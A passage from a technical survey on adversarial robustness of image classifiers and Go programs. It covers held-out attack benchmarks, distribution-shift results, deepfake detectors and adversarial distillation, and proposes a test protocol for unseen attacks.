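Suppose a model's losses under three attacks are 1, 1 and 2.5. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5, so with β = 1 the total is 2. A model with a loss of 1.6 under every attack has a higher average but a lower total. The hope is that a model with similar losses under the known attacks will also have a similar loss under a new one.

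With REx, Ibrahim and colleagues improved accuracy against a combination of attacks from 16.9%, for the best earlier method, to 23.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.4% to 25.9% on handwritten digits. Their tests included AutoAttack and stronger settings of familiar attacks, none of which they used in training. There had been good reason to doubt that REx would work, because methods of this kind often do no better than ordinary training on the pooled data, and they usually assume that the domains stay fixed, whereas attacks change whenever the network's weights do. REx usually lowered accuracy on unaltered images and under the weaker attacks, and the attacks together still defeated the CIFAR-10 network on about three images out of four.

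### Snow, warping and other unforeseen changes

All these norms measure changes to pixel values. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) designed a broader benchmark, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its first version had six test attacks: ℓ1 changes, warping, fog, snow, striped noise called Gabor noise, and changes to the compressed JPEG form of an image. The attacker uses gradients to search for the most damaging version of each, for example by adjusting the brightness of individual snowflakes.

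Kang and colleagues do not allow designers to train on the test attacks. To score a model on one attack, they add up its accuracies at six attack strengths, divide by the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training on that attack, and multiply by 100. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as models trained on that attack.

They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasing ℓ∞ budgets, measured in levels out of 255.

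| Training budget | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness to both unseen attacks and ℓ∞ attacks improved as the attack budget used in training rose to 4. Beyond 8, robustness to unseen attacks declined, although robustness to ℓ∞ attacks was still rising at 16. A designer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the network trained at 16 over the one trained at 4.

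Training against ℓ2 attacks reached 50.7 on the unseen attacks. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the training doubled the computation but raised the score only to 50.9. Training on randomly altered images, without an adversary, raised the score of a single architecture from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

In a revised version with the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the collection to 19 attacks. The main score is the mean accuracy against eight of them at medium strength. A human study checked that the images were still recognisable. The table shows results on the full ImageNet dataset.

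| Network and training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

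Adversarial training clearly helps the ResNet-50 against attacks that weren't used in training. But DINOv2, a large network trained without an adversary, scores highest, and ConvNeXt-V2 beats every ResNet-50 despite having no ℓ∞ robustness. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore a poor guide to robustness against other changes. The models differ in size and training data, so these results don't show that adversarial training is useless for large networks.

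The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The ViT-base network was 52.6% accurate under the JPEG attack but only 8.1% accurate when the attacker overlaid coloured polygons. DINOv2 had the opposite pattern, with 14.3% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 46.2% under the polygon attack. The JPEG attack spreads small changes over the image, much as an ℓ∞ attack does, which may explain why ℓ∞ training helped so much against it.

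### A bound for unseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a condition under which robustness to one set of changes extends to a larger set. They divide the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier. The variation V is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images. If V refers to the larger set, then

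worst-case loss on the larger set − worst-case loss on the training set ≤ ρσV

Here σ limits how fast the classifier's scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The proof is short:

1. Both sets include the unaltered image, so the worst loss in the training set is at least the loss on that image.
2. The most damaging change in the larger set moves the features by at most the variation for that image.
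3. The scores therefore change by at most σ times this distance, and the loss by at most ρ times that. Averaging over images gives the bound.

If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and V is 0.1, the unseen attack can add at most 0.2 to the loss. A small V isn't enough to make a good model, though, because a network that computes the same features for every image has a V of zero but can't tell the images apart.

The bigger problem is that the designer doesn't know the larger set, so can't measure V on it. Dai and colleagues assume that low variation on the training set implies low variation on the larger one. This is plausible when the unseen attack is a larger version of the known one. If the features were linear in the pixels, for example, doubling the radius of a norm ball would double the variation. But if training only changes brightness, a feature could show no variation in training and still change a lot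 when the image is rotated.

Dai and colleagues added the training-set variation to the loss as a penalty, which improved robustness to unseen attacks on several datasets. They also combined it with perceptual adversarial training, which limits the adversary using an estimate of how different two images look to a person. Against attacks based on that measure, the penalty improved robust accuracy by 21%. The perceptual limit already allows much of what many other attacks can do, so good results against those attacks are only partial evidence of robustness to new ones.

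### New opponents for a Go program

Image attacks run a new search for each picture, but an opponent in a board game can learn a whole strategy. Go programs play far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that beats them reliably. The attacker gets the program to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, which the program wrongly judges to be safe. A human player also learned to win this way without a computer's help.

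Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They considered Go a favourable case for robustness because the game is zero-sum, each player has a limited choice of moves, and a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary skill to become robust.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence by starting a small share of its practice games from hand-made positions with such rings. The updated program defended well against the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. One used a different trick, getting the program to give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, well above the 64 at which the program is superhuman. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training the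 program. Another attacker still used rings and won 56% of games against a later version that examined 65,536 positions per move.

The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. It soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on and could still beat earlier ones. But the attacker from the final round won 42% of games even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

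A separately trained attacker did even better at lower search. It started from an early version of the original attacker and was not trained against the intermediate defenders. Using less than 5% of the defender's training computation, it won 81% of games against a defender that examined 512 positions per move. It won by forming another kind of ring, longer than the earlier ones. Repeated training still made the program harder to attack at high search than the original version. When the defender examined 1,024 positions per move instead of 256, the attacker needed slightly more than four times the computation, largely because each practice game required more computation.

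The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional architecture caused the vulnerability, but ring attacks beat that program too.

To a human player, the rings are all much the same, and the defence against one works against the others, but the programs seem to have learned each variant separately. The defender could still counter every old attack, so this failure differs from the forgetting that a pool of old opponents is meant to prevent in language-model self-play.

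In three of the rounds, the attacker did fairly badly against the newest defender. This was a misleading sign of progress, because the final attacker beat those defenders too, and the earlier attackers had probably just got stuck.

### A mismatch between machine and human concepts

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed a general reason why new attacks keep working. For each class, they consider the set of images that a network places in that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this set extends in far more directions than the set of images a person would recognise as that class, so any image lies close to the network's set for some wrong class.

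To sample the set for "cat", they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% sure that it sees a cat. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

(sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

The ratio uses the variances along independent directions. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 3 and 1 give 1.6. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. Real images of one class had a ratio of about 10, but samples from an ordinary network had a ratio of about 3,060, and most of those samples looked like noise.

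In a simplified model where the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid, each dimension the set lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance between the set and a random image. The squared distance is about 500 for a set with few dimensions and about 50 for one that fills the space.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions, and this was true across 18 networks. The most robust network had a ratio of about 250, which is still 25 times the ratio for real images. In the few classes where these networks came closest to the figure for humans, some samples looked like horses, dogs or deer. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet.

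The correlation is real, but the explanation is less certain because dimension alone doesn't determine distance. In the simplified model, a ball of radius 1 can have all 3,072 dimensions and still be at a squared distance of about 470 from a typical random image, because it is small. Salvatore and colleagues themselves say that dimension alone can't predict the distance.

The sampling method may also produce part of the result. The search starts from noise, which varies in every direction. If a network is easy to fool, the search can stop after a small move, so the samples keep nearly all of that variation. If the network is robust, the search has to move farther, which can remove much of it. Low robustness would then produce a high measured dimension even if high dimension did not cause low robustness.

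An experiment could separate these explanations by training a network to have smaller or lower-dimensional sets and then attacking it, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way. The argument plausibly explains why blocking one kind of change leaves so many others, but it doesn't yet show that lowering the dimension would produce robustness.

### A test protocol with held-out attacks

The following procedure covers all three ways of making the attack harder.

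1. **Divide the attacks before training.** Use some families for training, others for choosing settings and checkpoints, and keep the rest for the final test. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside their eight main attacks for testing and leave the other eleven for tuning. A family should be a kind of change, such as warping. PGD with more steps is a stronger search of the same family.
2. **Look for masking.** Besides a longer gradient search, run at least one gradient-free attack. Then raise the budget until the attacker could erase the image. If accuracy stays well above chance, the attack is broken.
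3. **Measure the trained threat.** Run AutoAttack at the training budget, together with an attack adapted to the defence, and count an image as robust only if it survives both. For the stronger ℓ∞ model in the table of norms, AutoAttack took about 6,700 passes per image, so a sample of 1,000 images may be the practical choice.
4. **Plot several budgets and norms.** A quick search is enough to reject a weak candidate. If its curve is already below a rival's curve from a longer search, more searching can only lower it further.
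5. **Run the held-out families once.** Report each family's accuracy as well as the mean. Test an ordinary model of the same architecture for comparison and, if possible, one trained on the held-out attack, which shows how much robustness was achievable.
6. **Train new opponents where the real opponent can learn.** Freeze the final model and train several attackers from starting points that played no part in its training. Report their success rates alongside the computation they used.
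7. **Replace any family that influences the design.** If a designer changes the model after seeing its result on snow, snow becomes a tuning attack, and the next final test needs a new family.

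## Does the robustness carry over to new data distributions?

Even a test with held-out attacks usually draws its images from the same source as the training data. In use, the camera, the place or the people may be different. Suppose several hospitals train a tumour classifier against an adversary and give it to another hospital, whose tissue images look different. The new hospital might hope for three things:

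- The classifier still resists small attacks on the new images.
- It makes fewer errors on unaltered new images than an ordinary classifier would.
- It is a better starting point for retraining on a different task.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested the first two on real tissue images. They trained networks on images from four hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital left out of training, with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

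| Training | Familiar hospitals, unaltered | Familiar hospitals, AutoAttack | New hospital, unaltered | New hospital, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.4% | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| PGD | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 85.9% | 90.5% | 67.6% |

The adversarially trained networks kept much of their resistance to attack, but neither beat the ordinary network on unaltered images from the new hospital. The 61.0% is also less impressive than it looks. If half the images show a tumour, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50% under any attack.

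### What a ball of distributions guarantees

A game over a ball of distributions bounds the loss for every distribution in the ball, whether the change comes from an attacker or from using data from a new hospital, but it gives no information about distributions outside the ball.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives the bound for a Wasserstein ball. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving an input from z₀ to z, for example the squared distance between them. The ball of radius ρ contains every distribution that the adversary can reach from the training data at an average cost of at most ρ. For any price γ ≥ 0, the average loss under each of these distributions is at most

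γρ + average over z₀ of max over z of [loss at z − γ × c(z, z₀)]

If an input moves from z₀ to z, the loss at z is at most the bracketed maximum for z₀ plus γ × c(z, z₀). Averaging this inequality over all the moves, whose average cost is at most ρ, proves the bound. In training, the learner lowers the bound's second term, and the adversary looks for moves that raise the loss by more than γ times their cost.

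Suppose the training inputs are −1 and 1, equally common, and the loss at z is z². The training loss is 1. With ρ = 0.25 and γ = 3, the adversary's best move takes 1 to 1.5, where the loss is 2.25 and the penalty is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The bracketed maximum is then 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5, and by symmetry it is the same for −1. The bound is 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25. Moving the inputs to −1.5 and 1.5 reaches the limit ρ exactly and gives a loss of 2.25, so no smaller bound would hold.

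If every input rises by 0.4 when the model goes into use, the average squared move is 0.16. The new distribution is inside the ball, and the loss is 1.16, well below the bound of 2.25. If every input instead rises by 2, the average squared move is 4 and the loss is 5. The bound doesn't apply in this case, because the distribution is far outside the ball.

The same calculation with γ = 3 gives a valid bound at any radius, but the bound is loose at most of them. At a radius of 4 it gives 13.5, when the true worst case is 9. A tight bound at a larger radius needs a smaller γ, which makes the adversary's problem harder. At γ = 1 or below, the maximum in the example is infinite. In a neural network, the search may miss the true maximum when γ is small, and the number it produces is then not a valid bound. A guarantee for the whole population, and not just the training sample, also needs an allowance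 for sampling error that grows with the number of parameters.

### When the ball has to be too large

A ball large enough to contain a real shift may also contain changes that no model could withstand. Suppose each image has two features, shape and brightness. Shape is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, while brightness is 0 for every image in training and 2 for every image in use. If the radius limits the average squared distance that images move, the ball needs a radius of 4 to contain this shift. But a radius of 1 lets the adversary move every shape to 0, where the classes look identical and no classifier does better than guessing. Training with a radius of 4 would therefore teach the learner nothing, even though a classifier that used only shape would make no errors under the real shift.

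The designer can fix this by changing the cost. If changes in brightness cost only 1% as much, the real shift costs 0.04 and fits into a ball of radius 0.05. Moving a shape to 0 still costs 1, so the adversary can do this to at most 5% of the images. Training now favors a model that ignores brightness and relies on shape.

A well-chosen set can therefore help even when a general ball can't, but the designer has to know roughly what will change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a way to learn this from data. A separate model learns a natural kind of variation, such as a change in contrast, and the classifier trains on the variations this model produces. Two such models, one for brightness and one for contrast, can also be combined. In one set of experiments, classifiers trained on easier traffic-sign images remained accurate on harder ones, and their lead over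 the baseline grew as the images became harder. These tests made a known kind of change more severe, so they don't show how the method handles kinds of change the variation model never learned.

### Robust accuracy on shifted images

For most real shifts, a designer has no such model and no known radius, so they have to measure the effect of the shift. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) included an early analysis of robust models under distribution shift. It found a linear relation between results on familiar and shifted data, but for only three shifts and 39 models, according to the OODRobustBench project page.

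*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 706 models and 23 shifts. Fifteen shifts are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. The other eight, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, are natural shifts such as newly collected photographs or artistic renditions of the same classes. On each shifted dataset, the attacker used the same kind and size of perturbation as in training.

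| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in robust accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
| Predicted ceiling on shifted data | 66% | 71% | 43% |

Robust accuracy falls much more under some shifts than others, which averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, it fell by 30 points with fog, 32 with altered contrast and 38 on artistic renditions, but by only 9 with Gaussian noise.

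For most shifts, robust accuracy on familiar images closely predicted robust accuracy on shifted images, with a straight line explaining more than 90% of the variation between models. Ordinary accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images did not predict robust accuracy on shifted ones. The predicted ceilings in the table come from extending these lines to 100% robust accuracy on familiar images. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% on familiar images to 44.4% on shifted ones, and a much weaker one fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, so each extra point on familiar images corresponded to about 0.7 points on shifted ones. Continuing at that rate to 100% gives about 65%, close to the 66% that Li and colleagues calculated from all the models.

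They describe this as diminishing returns, because the stronger network lost 26 points and the weaker one only 18. But the stronger network kept 63% of its robust accuracy, compared with 58% for the weaker one, and was still far ahead after the shift. Improving robustness on familiar data is therefore worthwhile, though it may help very little under some shifts. On ImageNet, ten extra points of robustness on familiar images brought only about one extra point in fog. The ceilings are also less certain than the trend, because the best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison was almost 30 points short of perfect robustness.

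Some models fall far below the line. One training method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, five times the average loss, and dropped from 22nd place to 57th when the ranking included shifted data and unseen attacks. Dai and colleagues' variation penalty moved a network slightly above the line. The network scored 31.4% on shifted CIFAR-10 images under attack, compared with 30.2% for PGD training, but its ordinary accuracy on familiar images was 72.9% instead of 83.4%. Combining several attacks with REx, which had looked promising against unseen attacks, gave only 26.2% on shifted images under attack.

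A designer can estimate how much robustness a model loses on new data without labeling that data, by measuring how often two models give the same answer on attacked images. For pairs of robust CIFAR-10 models, agreement on familiar images predicted agreement on a newly collected test set almost perfectly, and it did nearly as well under impulse noise. The designer can then use the line relating agreement on familiar and new images in place of the unknown line for robust accuracy.

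### Ordinary errors and lost resistance

Robust accuracy can fall on new data for two reasons. The model may make more ordinary errors, or attacks may succeed on more of the images it would otherwise get right. Alhamoud and colleagues report enough figures to separate the two causes. They trained networks on several domains at once and tested them on a domain left out of training. Their datasets include PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. The table shows their results for PGD training.

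| Dataset | Familiar, unaltered | Familiar, AutoAttack | New, unaltered | New, AutoAttack | Ordinary network: new, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 80.2% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% | 58.9% |
| VLCS | 79.7% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 47.1% | 74.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% | 44.1% |

On familiar PACS images, 82% of the network's correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with 75% on the new domain. Most of the fall in accuracy under attack, from 76.0% to 56.7%, therefore came from errors the network makes even without an attack. The same is true of OfficeHome and VLCS. At the new hospital, however, accuracy without an attack hardly changed, while the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack fell from 87% to 67%. On TerraIncognita that share fell from 74% to 14%, so the network lost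 nearly all its resistance to the attack as well as most of its accuracy. The general conclusion that robustness carries over to new domains is too optimistic for that dataset.

A designer also can't judge the danger by how different the new images look. Alhamoud and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of an input and can prove that small changes won't alter the result. Photographs were the PACS domain least like the others by a standard measure of visual similarity. Yet when photographs were the new domain, the method guaranteed robustness to slightly larger sideways shifts of the image than it did on familiar data.

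### Deepfake detectors on a new dataset

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, January 2026) reports a less favourable result. The benchmark trained five detectors of faked faces on FaceForensics++ and tested them on both that dataset and Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes come from a different method. The attacks were PGD, FGSM and FPBA. FPBA was designed for such detectors and alters an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. The table shows how often attacked images fooled the detectors. "Other design" means that the attacker prepared the images on a detector with a different architecture.

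| Attacks used in training | Familiar data, same design | Familiar data, other design | New data, same design | New data, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, prepared on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

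Every kind of training helped greatly on familiar data. Of the methods in the table, only FPBA training lowered the attacks' success rate on the new dataset, and FGSM training raised it by more than ten points. Preparing the training attacks on all five designs nearly eliminated successful attacks prepared on other designs on familiar data, but this advantage disappeared on new data. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the patterns that the attacks leave in familiar images.

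The study also reports how much training reduced the success rate in relative terms. For PGD training on new data with the same design, this measure shows a 10.3% improvement even though the average success rate rose, probably because the relative change is calculated for each detector and then averaged. If the rate falls from 20% to 10% on one detector and rises from 80% to 96% on another, the average rate rises from 50% to 53%, but the average relative change is a 15% improvement.

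These results don't fully test the two-player game, because the adversary prepared its images in advance using ordinary detectors and didn't respond as the new detectors learned. The test attacks were also made using ordinary detectors, so the 1.1% doesn't measure how well the trained detectors would withstand an attack aimed at them. Some of the errors counted as successful attacks on new data may have occurred without any attack. Even so, someone who tested only on familiar data would have expected a large improvement on new data, where there was little or none.

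### Attacks that start from unfamiliar inputs

An attacker can also start from images that belong to none of the model's classes. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) made small changes to unrelated pictures and random noise to make a CIFAR-10 network give a chosen answer, such as "airplane". Against a network trained with PGD, attacks that started from ordinary test images produced the chosen answer 22.9% of the time. Attacks that started from noise did so 87.9% of the time, and the network's average confidence in these answers was 86%. A defence with a mathematical proof of robustness around familiar images did better, but the rate still rose from 15.1% to 29.1%.

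Adversarial training controls the network's answers only near the training images, so there was no reason to expect it to help near random noise. Robust accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, because an image of noise has no correct class. The failure matters when a system accepts inputs from anyone. Sehwag and colleagues made a commercial moderation service label harmless images as objectionable and fooled traffic-sign classifiers with logos.

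To fix this, they changed the uncertainty set. They added a class for inputs that belong to none of the others and trained the network to put unfamiliar images into it, even under attack. Training on as little as 0.5% of an unfamiliar dataset made a large difference, and some of the benefit extended to unfamiliar datasets they had not trained on.

### Ordinary accuracy on shifted images

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) points out that adversarial training still tends to lower accuracy on familiar unaltered images. This disadvantage carried over to new data in the domain experiments above, where PGD training was 5 to 17 points less accurate than ordinary training on unaltered images from the four new domains. TRADES was more robust than PGD training but usually even less accurate on these images.

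Corruptions such as noise are a more favourable case, because they change pixels in somewhat the same way as the adversary does. Li and colleagues note that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images. But a network that is accurate on corrupted images can still be vulnerable to attack. CARD-Deck, the leading method on RobustBench's corruption ranking, classified 83.5% of their shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack and 0.5% under attack. Their most robust network scored 76.0% and 44.4%, so CARD-Deck would be the better choice for a designer who expects bad weather and poor cameras but no attacks.

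Serrano and colleagues found that adversarial training made deepfake detectors better at telling fakes from genuine images on the new dataset, though most kinds of this training also made them easier to attack there. The detectors gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image 79.8% of the time before adversarial training and between 81.7% and 82.9% of the time after it.

Features that tiny adversarial changes can reverse may still survive natural shifts such as blur, noise or compression. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* makes this distinction, so it tests these features separately on corrupted medical images. A model that gives them up to resist an adversary may lose information that would have remained useful under such shifts.

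In the largest comparison of these properties, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) retrained more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. Among the measures available from familiar data, ordinary accuracy best predicted accuracy after the shift, and the error rate under attack added little to the prediction. This shows that a low error rate under attack is a poor reason to expect good results on shifted data. The study used ordinary training, so it doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training.

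Wenzel and colleagues also found many exceptions to the straight-line relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. On some pairs of datasets, networks with nearly equal accuracy on the familiar data had very different accuracy on the shifted data, and on other pairs every network failed on the shifted data. The best predictor of accuracy on one shifted dataset was accuracy on another, so a designer who can collect data from even one new place should use it for testing.

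### When perturbations reduce reliance on a misleading clue

Many failures on new data come from clues that work only in the training data, such as the water behind the birds in Waterbirds. Worst-group training deals with these clues directly if the designer has group labels. Earlier theory suggested that adversarial training increases a model's reliance on such clues. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that it can also reduce that reliance.

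Their model has two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the other, the clue, agrees with it in only a given share of the training examples. They train a linear classifier and perturb the data to fool it. They then train a second classifier on the perturbed data and test it on data where the clue is useless.

A rough calculation shows how either result is possible. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the signal of both features by the same amount, say 0.5. If the clue is right 70% of the time, the examples where it is wrong cancel much of its signal, so its average signal is 40% of full strength. If it is right 95% of the time, the average is 90%.

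| Strength of core feature | Strength of clue | Clue is right | Core signal lost | Clue signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 70% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 4 | 70% | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 2 | 95% | 13% | 28% |
| 2 | 4 | 95% | 25% | 14% |

In the first three rows, the attack removes a larger share of the clue's signal than of the core feature's, so the second classifier should rely on the clue less. In the last row, the clue is stronger than the core feature and almost always right, and the attack makes the core feature relatively weaker. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. Small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data when the clue was only moderately reliable, or when the core feature was easier to learn. The perturbations reduced accuracy when a highly reliable clue was easier to learn than the core feature.

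An ℓ2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier. The classifier gives the clue less weight than it would give a fully reliable feature of the same strength, so the core feature loses a larger share of its signal. ℓ2 perturbations therefore brought no consistent improvement. Standard adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar results to the two-stage version. However, all the experiments used artificial data with two features, and it is hard to measure how separable the features of a real photograph are. The analysis therefore explains why experiments disagree, but a designer can't use it to predict which case applies.

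### Retraining a robust network for another task

The third hope, that adversarial training gives a better starting point for retraining, has stronger support, though most of the evidence is several years old. As Alhamoud and colleagues recount, Salman and colleagues found in 2020 that networks trained adversarially on ImageNet were more accurate on other tasks after retraining than ordinary ImageNet networks were. Utrera and colleagues suggested in 2021 that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and Deng and colleagues proved that the advantage holds under certain conditions.

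These findings are compatible with the poor results on new domains, because retraining uses labelled examples from the new task. A network may compute a useful feature, such as an outline, but have a last layer that uses it badly on new images. Retraining can correct the last layer, but this doesn't help a hospital that has to use the classifier as is.

The 2020 comparison also covered only ImageNet networks of that time. Designers now often start from much larger networks trained on more varied data, such as DINOv2, so they should include one of these in their comparison before choosing the robust network.

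A retrained model can be more accurate and still be vulnerable to attacks. If the designer retrains all the weights on unaltered images, training no longer includes the adversary, so nothing preserves the old robustness. Keeping the early layers fixed is safer because stable features limit how far an attack can change the scores, as in the bound of Dai and colleagues. But the early layers learned to be stable on the old images, so the designer has to measure their stability again on the new ones.

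A related problem is how to pass robustness to a smaller network for the same task. In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns from the outputs of a robust teacher while training on attacked images. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained the same small network with different CIFAR-10 teachers and tested it with AutoAttack.

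| Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's attacks that also work on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |
| 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

The strongest teacher, the 74% model of Bartoldson and colleagues, produced a student 8 points less robust than the weakest teacher's. Teacher size doesn't fully explain this, since the third teacher is smaller than the second. Lee and Chung trace the problem to teachers that remain very confident on images that fool the student. Those teachers' students showed robust overfitting, losing 5 to 7 points after the best checkpoint. Students became more robust when training gave more weight to examples where an attack made against the student also affects the teacher. Without that correction, a designer should choose a teacher by testing its students, because the teacher's own robust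 accuracy can be misleading.
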